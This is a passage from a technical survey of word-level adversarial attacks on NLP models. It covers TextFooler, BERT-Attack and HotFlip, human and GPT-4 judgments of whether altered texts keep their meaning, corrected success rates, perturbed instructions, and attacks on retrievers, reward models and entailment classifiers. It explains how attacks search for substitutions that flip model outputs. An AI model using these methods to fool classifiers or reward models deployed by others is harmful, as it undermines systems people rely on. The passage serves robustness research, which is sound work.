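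The study used 300 passages of Wikipedia text and had no labels to flip. Instead, it measured how badly the model predicted the altered passage, using the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens, and a higher value means worse predictions. The second measure compares what the model writes after the clean passage with what it writes after the altered one. It is the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The results for GPT-2 were:

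| Text | NLL | Change in continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.92 | 0 |
| 5% of tokens, random | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| 5% of tokens, HotFlip | 5.38 | 0.25 |
| 30% of tokens, random | 8.52 | 0.57 |
| 30% of tokens, HotFlip | 11.03 | 0.64 |

HotFlip did more damage than random tokens on both measures, here and on the five other small models in the study. But random tokens raised the NLL over 60% as much as HotFlip did, and HotFlip was almost certain to do better on that measure because it chooses its replacements to raise the NLL. The change in the continuation is a fairer test, and there, at 30%, random tokens did nearly as much damage as HotFlip.

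A control for word substitution should use random synonyms instead of random tokens, because synonyms disrupt the text much less. Replacing 5% of the words with WordNet synonyms raised GPT-2's NLL by only 0.30, compared with 0.89 for random tokens. For TextFooler, the natural control would replace each word the attack changed with a random candidate that passed the same filters. If, hypothetically, TextFooler flipped 60 answers out of 100 and the control flipped 20, about 40 of the successes would depend on TextFooler's choice of replacements.

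Even this comparison somewhat favors the attack, because TextFooler may have tried dozens of candidates for each text while the control got one attempt. A fairer test of whether the search is better than luck would let the control draw new random synonyms until it has used as many queries as the attack.

Hauser and colleagues used random synonyms to test how fragile the successful texts are. They made eight copies of each text, replaced 40% of the words in each copy (leaving out very common ones) with random neighbors whose cosine similarity was above 0.5, and added up the classifier's scores for the copies. They had also trained the classifier on similar replacements. Together, the two steps cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85% to 4%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The extra training alone cut the success rate only to 52%, so many of the adversarial texts worked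 only with the exact words the attack had found. The 4% probably overstates the protection, however, because the attack seems to have targeted the classifier without the eight copies. An attacker who knew about them could search for texts that fool the whole system.

### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Human studies of these attacks have reached very different conclusions, partly because their participants answered different questions. In the 2018 study by Alzantot and colleagues, volunteers only judged the sentiment, and their labels matched the original ones 92.3% of the time. Participants in later studies judged whether the meaning was the same, which is a harder test for an attack to pass.

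*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), by several of the researchers behind the TextAttack library, reports how people judged TextFooler's altered IMDB, Yelp and MR reviews. Asked whether the meaning was preserved, they were "Not sure" on average. The researchers then tested the stricter version of TextFooler with the grammar checker. According to Hauser and colleagues, its similarity thresholds (0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences) were set at the point where people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The judges' average answer for the stricter version's texts was "Agree". Participants correctly guessed whether a computer had altered a text 58.8% of the time, over ten points less often than for the original TextFooler. But the attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of the three datasets.

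An average rating of "Not sure" doesn't show how many texts were valid. If half the texts were perfect and half were nonsense, the average would be the same as if every text were mediocre. To find out how many were valid, researchers have to count the texts or replacements that reach some standard.

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge single replacements. For each of four attacks on BERT, they took 100 replacements and showed the workers the 11 words around each one before and after the change, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserves the fragment's meaning from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"), where 5 is "Somewhat Agree".

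| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is the source of the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks are invalid. No one rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of valid texts from the ratings of single replacements, on the assumption that a text is valid only if all its replacements are:

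P(valid text) = Σ p(i) × vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful texts with i replacements and v is the share of replacements that are valid. For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so a text has a 24% chance of being valid with one replacement, 6% with two and 1% with three.

The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too generous, since people are probably less willing to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each change would be fine alone. But the estimate could also be too low. Good replacements may well cluster in certain texts, because some texts are full of words with close synonyms and others have none. Suppose every text has two replacements, and both are good in a quarter of the texts and bad in the rest. Then a quarter of the replacements and a quarter of the texts are valid, but the formula would estimate that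 only about 6% of the texts are.

An attack also doesn't need to meet a standard this strict. If it changes "actors" to "performers' troupe" in a furious review, a worker might well say that the fragment's meaning has changed, but the review is still negative. On the other hand, Hauser and colleagues argue that people overlook bad replacements when they compare two long documents, so studies that show whole texts tend to be too lenient. Both points seem right, and together they would explain much of the gap between 92% and 4%.

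Judges in the study by Chen and colleagues, who had to consider both the label and the words that determine it, accepted an intermediate share of the texts: 20% of those from a synonym-based attack and 25.5% of those from an attack that used a masked language model to propose substitutes.

### Correcting the success rate

If people judge a sample of an attack's successful texts, the correction is simple:

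corrected success rate = raw success rate × valid share of successes

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, report the success rates of five attacks before and after removing the invalid texts. They did this once with human judges and once with GPT-4. In the table, the valid share is the human-filtered rate divided by the raw rate, and the similarity is the average score from the Universal Sentence Encoder:

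| Attack | Raw success | Similarity | Success after human filtering | Valid share | Success after GPT-4 filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 86.1 | 45.2% | 56% | 39.7% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 86.9 | 11.7% | 12% | 13.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 86.3 | 29.0% | 33% | 29.1% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 86.5 | 17.8% | 18% | 20.0% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 85.8 | 28.8% | 31% | 35.3% |

A2T is a 2021 attack that uses counter-fitted vectors and several filters, including a limit on the share of words it may change. The last row shows a 2019 variant of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

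TextFooler's corrected success rate is 98.8% × 18% = 17.8%. The paper defines the figures in its human and GPT-4 columns as success rates after filtering, and the drops listed next to them (98.8 − 17.8 = 81.0) fit only that definition. The caption calls them "validity rates", which is easy to misread as meaning that 17.8% of the successful texts were valid. This mistake makes little difference for TextFooler, whose raw rate is almost 100%, but it would lower A2T's corrected rate from 45% to 36%.

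After the correction, BAE drops from the highest success rate of the five attacks to the lowest, and A2T moves from last to first. The similarity scores don't predict this change, since BAE's is the highest.

The valid share has its own sampling error. Suppose an attack has a raw success rate of 19.7%, and judges check 50 of its successful texts and accept 30 (an invented result). The valid share would be 60%, give or take 14 points. The corrected rate would be 11.8%, with a range of about 9% to 15% before adding the error in the raw rate.

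TextFooler's 18% in this table is not a reliable estimate for an attack on a large model. The valid share depends on the attack's candidates and filters, and probably on the target, because if a model withstands good synonyms, only bad ones can fool it. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT, its relative ALBERT and an LSTM, and they list the absence of large models such as LLaMA as a limitation.

### What strict filters throw away

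Removing invalid texts after the attack can make the target look more robust than it is. An attack stops at the first text that fools the model. If judges reject that text, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the attack might have found a valid text if it had continued.

Strict similarity filters reject some texts that people would accept. Chen and colleagues cite a review with two typing errors ("chancs" and "takke"), which a filter may reject as unnatural even though anyone can read it. Hauser and colleagues make the same objection to the 0.90 and 0.98 thresholds because their workers accepted some replacements with lower scores.

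Zhou and colleagues measured the loss. They ran A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler on MR with different filters and had GPT-4 check the successful texts. They also tried a filter of their own, a small language model that rates on a scale from 1 to 5 how well an altered text preserves the meaning. The averages over the four attacks were:

| Filter during the attack | Raw success | Success after GPT-4 filtering | Valid share |
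|---|---|---|---|
| The attacks' usual filters | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% |
| Sentence similarity of at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% |
| Sentence similarity of at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% |
| Rating of at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% |
| Rating of at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% |

Raising the similarity threshold to 0.95 makes most of the remaining successes valid, but it also removes most of the valid attacks. With the usual filters, the attacks find valid texts for about a quarter of the reviews, so the 4.7% figure alone would wrongly suggest that the models are nearly safe. The stricter version of TextFooler, whose success rate fell by 71 points or more, may also have lost some valid attacks.

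With a minimum rating of 3, the attacks found more valid texts than with their usual filters (37.8% compared with 25.6%). The rating filter rejects a bad candidate before it reaches the target model, so the attack tries another. The effect is larger for TextFooler alone. Against BERT on SST-2, 17.2% of its attempts produced a text rated at least 3 when Zhou and colleagues applied the ratings after the search, and 68.8% did when they applied them during the search.

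The 68.8% is probably too high, because an attack that searches for texts with good ratings will also find texts that the rating model overrates. On MR, GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of the texts that had passed with a rating of 3 or higher. The rating model was trained on GPT-4's ratings, so human judges might reject more. Rating the texts also raised the average time per successful attack on MR from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds.

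### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a substitute. They showed it the original and altered texts with the changed words marked, and asked it to rate how similar the meanings were from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). Its rating matched the human rating exactly 72% of the time and was within one point 99% of the time.

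The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because most of the adversarial texts had low ratings, with averages between 1.3 and 2.4 for the attacks on BERT, according to the small rating model. A judge who gave every text a 2 would be within one point of every 1, 2 and 3. A one-point difference can also change the success rate substantially. For TextFooler's attack on BERT with AG News, the rate was 23.3% if texts needed a rating of at least 2 to count as valid and 5.9% if they needed at least 3.

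The success rates after filtering are a better test. GPT-4's figure was within about two points of the human one for BAE, PWWS and TextFooler, but 5.5 points too low for A2T and 6.5 points too high for the genetic attack. Like the human judges, GPT-4 ranked A2T first and BAE last. This suggests that GPT-4 can roughly rank attacks, though errors on individual texts may cancel out even when the totals match closely.

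The small rating model matched human ratings exactly 86% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. This is surprising, because the model was trained on about 12,000 of GPT-4's ratings and its own ratings agreed with GPT-4's only 66% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the specialized training, but it needs to be repeated on another sample before anyone relies on it.

The GPT-4 version used was from November 2023, and current models are presumably better at judging meaning. A better judge could still share the target's mistakes, especially if the two models are the same or closely related. Suppose the target treats "sterling" in a film review as negative. A judge with the same weakness would conclude that changing "superb" to "sterling" had reversed the meaning, and would reject a valid adversarial example.

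A researcher can limit such errors by having people check part of the model's work. Suppose, for illustration, that a model accepts 300 of 1,000 successful texts. People check a random sample from each group and find that 80% of the accepted texts and 10% of the rejected ones are valid. The estimated valid share is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. Checking only the accepted texts would have given 24%, because it would have missed the valid texts that the model rejected.

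## How results differ between sentiment, topic, question-answering and other tasks

Comparing tasks fairly requires using the same attack and the same kind of model on each. For such a comparison, Jin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets and ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each. The datasets were MR, Yelp and IMDB, which contain reviews; AG News, which contains news items; and a set of whole articles, either real or fake, from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle.

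| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The margin of error on each success rate is about two points, so MR, AG News and IMDB are too close to rank. Yelp was somewhat easier to attack and fake news somewhat harder. Fake news was also harder to attack with the two older networks that Jin and colleagues tested, where TextFooler overturned 84% and 83% of correct answers, compared with about 96% or more on every other dataset.

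TextFooler easily made real articles look fake to the classifier, but making fake articles look real was much harder. Jin and colleagues don't give separate rates, but if half the articles were real and the attack succeeded on all of them, it would have succeeded on about 60% of the fake ones. One possible reason for the difference is that clumsy synonyms make an article look less professional, which the classifier may have learned to associate with fake news. So the success rate on a dataset can depend on its mix of labels.

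Attacks with similar success rates can also damage the text by different amounts. The altered AG News items had an average similarity of 0.57 to the originals, compared with 0.86 for IMDB reviews. The difference mostly reflects the share of words changed, which accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity across the classification results. Human judges gave the original and altered MR reviews the same label 92% of the time, but Jin and colleagues did not run this test on AG News, where the altered texts were probably worse.

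### Four possible explanations

The table doesn't show that longer texts are easier to attack, even though they give the attacker more words to try. The success rate rises slightly from MR to Yelp, then falls for the two datasets with the longest texts. Length mainly affects the number of queries needed, and TextFooler used 27 times as many on fake news as on MR. Length therefore matters a great deal when the attacker can make only a few queries, as in the earlier tests with 100 queries.

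Having more labels doesn't necessarily make a model's answer easier to change, even though it adds possible wrong answers. With two labels, the answer changes once the right label's probability falls below 0.5. With four, the model still chooses the right label at 0.40 if the others have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. AG News is the only dataset in the table with more than two labels, and its success rate is the same as MR's. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of labels, because the two datasets differ in other ways.

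The number of labels matters more when an attack chooses replacements at random than when it searches for ones that work. If random changes reduce a model to guessing, it will still be right half the time with two labels and a quarter of the time with four, so the attack's success rate can't exceed about 50% with two labels or 75% with four. An attack that searches can exceed these limits because it keeps trying replacements until the model's answer is wrong.

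Another possibility is that sentiment often depends on one or two words, while a topic depends on many. TextFooler changed about three words in a typical MR review and nine or ten in an AG News item, which is only twice as long. In one film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the LSTM's classification. A sports story might contain a team's name, a score and the word "coach", all of which point to the same topic.

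But the choice of words matters for news as well. In the test with randomly chosen words described earlier, TextFooler's success rate fell to 14% on AG News, compared with 21% on MR. Random choice would have worked about as well as ranking if every word in a news item contributed equally to the topic. The topic seems to depend on several important words, so the attack has to change more of the text, but it succeeds just as often.

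A model that starts out less confident should be easier to fool. Jin and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities, and clean accuracy is a poor substitute. BERT was most accurate on fake news and Yelp, where attacks had their lowest and highest success rates, respectively. Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models are generally harder to attack, but this compares models on the same task. A better test would group the texts within one dataset by the model's starting confidence and compare success rates across the groups.

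### When right answers are partly luck

Clean accuracy affects an attack's success rate more when it is close to the accuracy of guessing. This is one reason CEAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 46% on StrategyQA but only 20% on SST-2.

Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest. To get 60% on yes/no questions, it needs to know only 20 answers out of 100. It guesses the other 80 and gets 40 of them right, so two-thirds of its 60 right answers are luck. With accuracy a and K equally likely options, the lucky share of the right answers is:

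(1 − a) / ((K − 1) × a)

Suppose that rewording a question makes the model guess again if its original answer was a guess, but doesn't affect its other answers. One rewording would turn 20 of the 40 lucky guesses wrong, for a success rate of 20/60 = 33%. Rewording the remaining 20 questions again would raise the rate to 50%, and repeated attempts would bring it close to 67%. An attack could therefore reach 46% by changing only lucky guesses.

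The same calculation applies to the four-option law exam questions that Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, gave to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model and task | Options | Clean accuracy | Lucky share of right answers | Success rate from one new guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 2 | 91% | 10% | 5% |
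| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 4 | 62% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 2 | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5, law exams in English | 4 | 48% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5, law exams in German | 4 | 40% | 50% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5, law exams in English | 4 | 74% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5, law exams in German | 4 | 51% | 32% | 24% |

The last two columns are calculations, not test results, and real models don't divide questions cleanly into known and unknown. Some of their errors are confident mistakes rather than guesses, so fewer of their right answers are luck than the calculations assume. The unguided attack in Formento and colleagues' tests is also evidence against such a simple division. It let Llama reword each StrategyQA question up to 20 times but overturned only 1.7% of its right answers. If every rewording had produced a new guess, the rate would have been far higher. Perhaps few of the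 rewordings passed the similarity filter, or perhaps Llama slightly favoured one answer and only certain words could change it.

Either way, the 46% doesn't show that the attack is better at changing answers the model knows. A researcher could get a more informative figure by harmlessly rewording each question several times, then attacking only the questions the model gets right in every version.

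### Legal and reading questions

The law exams come from LEXam, a collection of questions in English and German. Ioannou and colleagues altered them by giving each token a 15% chance of being replaced with a word that BERT predicted would fit the context. They did not search for damaging replacements, so the results show how random substitutions affect Gemini, not what a determined attacker could achieve.

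Both versions of Gemini did worse after the substitutions. Performance fell most on open questions, where the model writes an answer and another Gemini model scores it from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did fairly well, especially on multiple-choice questions.

Random typing errors did much less harm. When Ioannou and colleagues inserted random characters at about 30% of the positions in a question, Gemini 2.5's multiple-choice accuracy did not change in English and fell by four points in German. Its scores on open questions fell by 0.12 in English and 0.43 in German. Typing errors probably do less harm because a reader can usually recover a misspelled word, whereas a replacement removes the original word.

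Replacing a word can also change a question's correct answer. For example, if BERT replaced "theft" with "robbery" in a hypothetical exam question, the question would describe a different crime. Some of Gemini's apparent errors may therefore be correct answers to the altered questions.

Ioannou and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on XQuAD, where the model answers simple questions about a short passage, by replacing 30% of the tokens, again without searching. The average score in English fell from 4.94 to 3.88, and the standard deviation rose from 0.28 to 1.67. Scores of 5 on 72% of the answers and 1 on the rest would give the same average and a standard deviation of 1.80. So Gemini probably still answered most questions well and got a minority badly wrong, rather than doing slightly worse on all of them. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because a replacement in the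 passage can remove the name or date that answers the question.

### Fact-checking

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, fine-tuned and tested three models that decide whether a claim is true or false. They used short claims from the FEVER dataset (about 8 tokens on average) and longer ones from FEVEROUS (about 25). They tested the models with the claim alone and with the claim together with the relevant evidence from Wikipedia.

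One of their attacks replaced 10% of the eligible words with random WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. It made no attempt to find the most damaging words. Accuracy before and after was:

| Model | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.4% → 75.5% | 94.3% → 84.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 89.4% → 85.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.8% → 73.8% | 90.3% → 81.5% | 61.7% → 58.0% | 85.0% → 82.1% |
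| Mistral-7B | 84.4% → 75.9% | 91.4% → 83.3% | 64.5% → 60.7% | 88.6% → 86.4% |

When the models were given evidence, accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points on FEVER and by 2 to 4 points on FEVEROUS. Changing 10% of the words alters roughly one word in a FEVER claim and two in a FEVEROUS claim, so accuracy fell more on the shorter claims even though fewer words changed. Length is a plausible reason, since an eight-word claim has few words that a checker can do without. But FEVEROUS also provides more pieces of evidence per claim, which may have helped the models.

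When the models had evidence, synonyms hurt their performance more than any of the five other simple changes that Leite and colleagues tried, including typing errors, translation into German and back, and paraphrases by a language model. Some of the answers counted as errors were probably correct, since a WordNet synonym in the wrong sense can make a true claim false. Leite and colleagues had people check that their own attack, which rewrites claims in a persuasive style, didn't change whether the claims were true, but they describe no such check for the synonyms.

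The small drops on FEVEROUS without evidence are also misleading because a random substitution applied to every text can turn wrong answers into right ones, whereas TextFooler attacks only texts the model already answers correctly. If a model is mostly guessing, random substitutions may change many of its answers but barely affect its accuracy.

Low clean accuracy can make an attack's success rate look too high and the drop in accuracy look too small. For example, a randomly chosen persuasive rewrite overturned about 31% of RoBERTa's correct answers on FEVEROUS without evidence. That alone would have lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, so the rewrites must also have corrected more than a third of the answers that were originally wrong.

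Leite and colleagues conclude that persuasive rewriting is far more damaging than synonym substitution. When RoBERTa was given evidence along with each FEVER claim, a random persuasive rewrite lowered its accuracy to 76.4%, compared with 84.5% for synonym substitution. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose the most damaging of 15 rewrites for each claim. The synonym attack had no such choice, so only the 76.4% is comparable with its result. A search over synonyms would presumably have done more damage too, but the study doesn't test one.

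### Retrievers and reward models

Some models give each text a score instead of a label. A retriever scores passages by how relevant they are to a search query, and a reranker re-sorts the top passages. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. An attacker can edit a bad text until such a model scores it higher than a good one.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, from February 2026, tests this with replacement words from ModernBERT, a newer masked language model. Unlike the legal and fact-checking tests, these attacks searched. At each step, a beam search made 256 altered versions of the text and kept the 16 best, including some from the previous step. It could continue for 512 steps. The results for models without any special training against attacks were:

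| Target | The attack succeeds if | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | An irrelevant passage ranks first | 100% | 34 |
| Reranker | An irrelevant passage ranks first | 93.8% | 88 |
| Reward model | A rejected answer outscores the preferred one | 99.3% | 49 |

The averages count each failure as 512 steps, so the successful attacks on the reranker took only about 60 steps. The search was still very large. At 256 versions per step, 49 steps require over 12,000 scores from the reward model, whereas TextFooler used 166 queries on a short film review. The attack on the retriever also had to move the edited passage to the top of a ranking against 8.8 million others, which is more than switching a classifier between two labels.

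Training the reward model on a combination of attacks lowered the success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%, but it raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83. The researchers therefore warn against reading the high success rates as a sign that training against attacks is useless. They chose a large step budget because even weak models can look robust when the attacker has few steps, and because it let them compare how many steps each model withstood.

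The near-100% rates show that a long search can nearly always raise the score enough, but they don't measure how often the model was wrong to raise it, because some of the edited texts may no longer have been bad. An attack that tries to raise a passage's relevance score may well add words from the query, and after 34 edits the passage might really be somewhat relevant. A rejected answer is less likely to become good by accident, but a person would still have to check.

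### Changing the instruction instead of the input

The attacks described so far change the text that the model judges, so each altered text can cause only one wrong answer. Changing an instruction, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", can affect the model's answers on every text it reads with that instruction. Finding such a change takes more computation, because the attacker has to test each new instruction on a whole set of texts.

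Researchers usually measure the result as a performance drop rate, the share of the original performance that the model loses. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the drop rate is 20%. The formula is the same as for the attack success rate, but the drop rate can be negative because the model can get more answers right with the new instruction than with the original.

*PromptRobust*, the 2023 test of altered instructions, adapted TextFooler, BERT-Attack and five other methods to search for instructions that lower a model's performance. On average, BERT-Attack lowered performance by 33% and TextFooler by 31%. The paper's introduction gives an average of 39% for word-level attacks, which doesn't match its detailed results. Misspellings lowered performance by 17% to 21%, and adding irrelevant text at the end lowered it by 11% or 12%. Instructions translated into English from other languages lowered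 it by 22%.

The drops also varied by task. The last column below averages all seven methods over Flan-T5-large, UL2 and ChatGPT, the three models that the researchers attacked directly on every task:

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | All methods, same three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 35% | 34% | 8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| Grammatical correctness (CoLA) | 43% | 45% | 17% |
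| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD V2) | 25% | 31% | 12% |
| Translation (UN documents) | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Translation (IWSLT) | 27% | 12% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 49% | 42% | 26% |

Much of the apparent difference between tasks in the TextFooler and BERT-Attack columns comes from differences in which models were tested. Translation appears much less vulnerable than sentiment classification, but the results for translation, reading comprehension and mathematics leave out Vicuna and Llama 2, the two models that lost the most performance on the other tasks. Vicuna lost 83% on SST-2. When the same three models are compared on every task, sentiment has the smallest drop and mathematics the largest.

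Even within one task, the results varied widely. The standard deviation of TextFooler's drop on SST-2 was 41 points, so attacking some instructions barely affected performance while attacking others reduced it sharply. Including three worked examples in the prompt reduced the average drop from 33% or 34% to 21%, presumably because the examples showed the model what to do even if the instruction was garbled.

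Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, ran similar searches against Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large. They kept the label names and very common words unchanged. In one case, TextFooler changed "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" to "Estimating the emotion of the given text". TextFooler's instructions lowered performance by an average of 17% across both models and three tasks, compared with 8% for misspellings. The average drop over both methods differed little between tasks, at 10% on CoLA, 13% on SST-2 and 14% on QNLI.

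These drops are smaller than those in *PromptRobust*, and the choice of models doesn't explain all of the difference. Flan-T5 Large lost an average of 6% in the 2025 tests, but about 18% on the same three tasks in the 2023 tests. The studies used different instructions and attacks, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

Agrawal and colleagues also asked the models to repair the altered instructions before using them. This reduced the average drop caused by misspellings from 7.7% to 1.6%, but reduced the drop caused by TextFooler only from 17.4% to 13.0%. A misspelled word usually has an obvious correction. The phrase "Estimating the emotion" is a little ungrammatical, but it contains no clue that the original word was "sentiment".

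Both studies use a search that picks the most damaging wording it can find, so their results overstate the effect of an ordinary user's mistake, even when the altered wording is plausible. Outside attackers often can't change the instruction, because the application's developer writes it. For most developers, the results are a reason to test several wordings of an instruction and include a few examples.

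## Entailment tasks

In an entailment task, the model compares two texts, and the right label can depend on how one word in the hypothesis relates to one word in the premise. For example, the premise "A man plays a guitar" entails the hypothesis "A man plays an instrument". If an attack replaces "instrument" with "piano", the hypothesis no longer follows, and most people would probably call it a contradiction. A model that changes its answer is then correct, but a researcher who keeps the old label would count the change as a successful attack.

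Hypotheses are also very short, averaging 8 words in SNLI and 11 or 12 in MNLI by Jin and colleagues' count, so a word chosen at random is likely to matter. In the earlier test with randomly chosen words, TextFooler still overturned 34% of BERT's correct answers on SNLI, a larger share than on film reviews or news items.

### Broader and narrower words

"Animal" is a broader word than "dog", and "poodle" is a narrower one. Suppose the premise and hypothesis start out identical, and an attack replaces "dog" in the hypothesis only:

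| Premise | Hypothesis with "animal" | Hypothesis with "poodle" |
|---|---|---|
| A dog is barking | Follows | Doesn't follow |
| No dog is barking | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| Every dog is barking | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| Every child has a dog | Follows | Doesn't follow |

Replacing a word in an ordinary positive hypothesis with a broader one makes the hypothesis weaker, so it still follows from the premise. Negation reverses this effect, so "No animal is barking" is stronger than "No dog is barking" because it also rules out barking foxes and seals. "Every" has the same effect as negation on the noun right after it, but not on a noun later in the sentence.

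The directions switch again if the attack alters the premise. "A poodle is barking" still entails "A dog is barking", but "An animal is barking" doesn't.

The label also affects whether a broader or narrower substitute is safe. If the premise "A man plays a guitar" contradicts the hypothesis "A man plays a piano", replacing "piano" with "instrument" turns the contradiction into an entailment. In positive statements, a broader word in the hypothesis preserves entailment and a narrower one preserves contradiction. Neither is safe when the label is neutral, since a broader word can make the hypothesis follow from the premise and a narrower one can make it contradict the premise.

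The usual filters don't check whether a substitution changes the entailment label. A part-of-speech filter accepts a swap between "poodle" and "dog" because both are nouns. The sentence-similarity filter has very little effect on texts this short. When Jin and colleagues switched it off, BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. They explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 tokens. In their example of a changed label, a premise about a running kid entails "a kid is running", but the label becomes neutral when "kid" is replaced with "girl".

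*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an MNLI example with a negated hypothesis, in which the articles on a website "are not able to be searched". TextFooler replaced "able" with "incapable", so the sentence now means, in clumsy wording, that people can search them. Counter-fitted vectors rarely allow an antonym as a substitute, but a single one can reverse the meaning of a hypothesis.

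A change of meaning doesn't always change the label, though. RTE is a small dataset with only two labels, for whether or not the hypothesis follows from the premise. One premise reports the death of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident", which doesn't follow. BERT-Attack changed the hypothesis to "david Reeve had an stroke", and BERT labeled it as following from the premise. The new words are far from synonyms of the old ones, but the premise doesn't support the new hypothesis either, so BERT made a real mistake. Researchers checking an entailment attack therefore need to have people label the new pair. If they asked only whether the meaning had stayed the same, they would reject this example and might well accept the one with "girl".

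### Attacks on the hypothesis

On SNLI, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded 95.8% of the time and changed 18.0% of the words, while the 2018 genetic attack succeeded 70.0% of the time and changed 23.0%. They list the target of both attacks as InferSent, a 2017 neural network that turns each sentence into a vector. But their figures for the genetic attack match those in its original paper, where Alzantot and colleagues describe a simpler target that adds up the word vectors of each sentence. The genetic attack also had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, so a wrong answer of "neutral" didn't count, while TextFooler could cause any wrong answer. The genetic attack had far fewer candidate replacements for each word, too, and could change only about two words in a typical hypothesis.

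Alzantot and colleagues attribute their genetic attack's lower success rate on SNLI to the short sentences. TextFooler did very well on equally short sentences, which suggests that the genetic attack's stricter rules mattered more. Li and colleagues later listed results for both attacks against BERT. On SNLI, the genetic attack reduced accuracy to 14.7% with 613 queries, and TextFooler reduced it to 4.0% with 60. If BERT's clean accuracy was the same in both tests, the success rates were about 84% and 96%, less than half the gap in the earlier comparison.

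The next table gives TextFooler's full results when it altered only the hypothesis. Each cell shows the accuracy before and after the attack, then the success rate. ESIM is another neural network designed for entailment. MNLI has a "matched" test set with the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" one with other kinds.

| Target | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
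| InferSent | 84.3% → 3.5% (95.8%) | 70.9% → 6.7% (90.6%) | 69.6% → 6.9% (90.1%) |
| ESIM | 86.5% → 5.1% (94.1%) | 77.6% → 7.7% (90.1%) | 75.8% → 7.3% (90.4%) |
| BERT | 89.4% → 4.0% (95.5%) | 85.1% → 9.6% (88.7%) | 82.1% → 8.3% (89.9%) |

The attack succeeded almost equally often against all three models, and more often on SNLI than on MNLI. Against BERT on SNLI, it changed an average of about 1.5 words per hypothesis.

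### Attacks on the premise

Li and colleagues attacked the premise and the hypothesis separately. The table shows the success rates against BERT, with the approximate number of words changed in brackets (the average share of words changed, multiplied by the average length):

| Dataset | Attack | Hypothesis altered | Premise altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | TextFooler | 95.5% (1.5) | 76.7% (6.0) |
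| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 91.7% (1.0) | 82.0% (1.7) |
| MNLI, matched | TextFooler | 88.7% (1.7) | 70.3% (5.6) |
| MNLI, matched | BERT-Attack | 90.7% (1.0) | 86.0% (1.7) |
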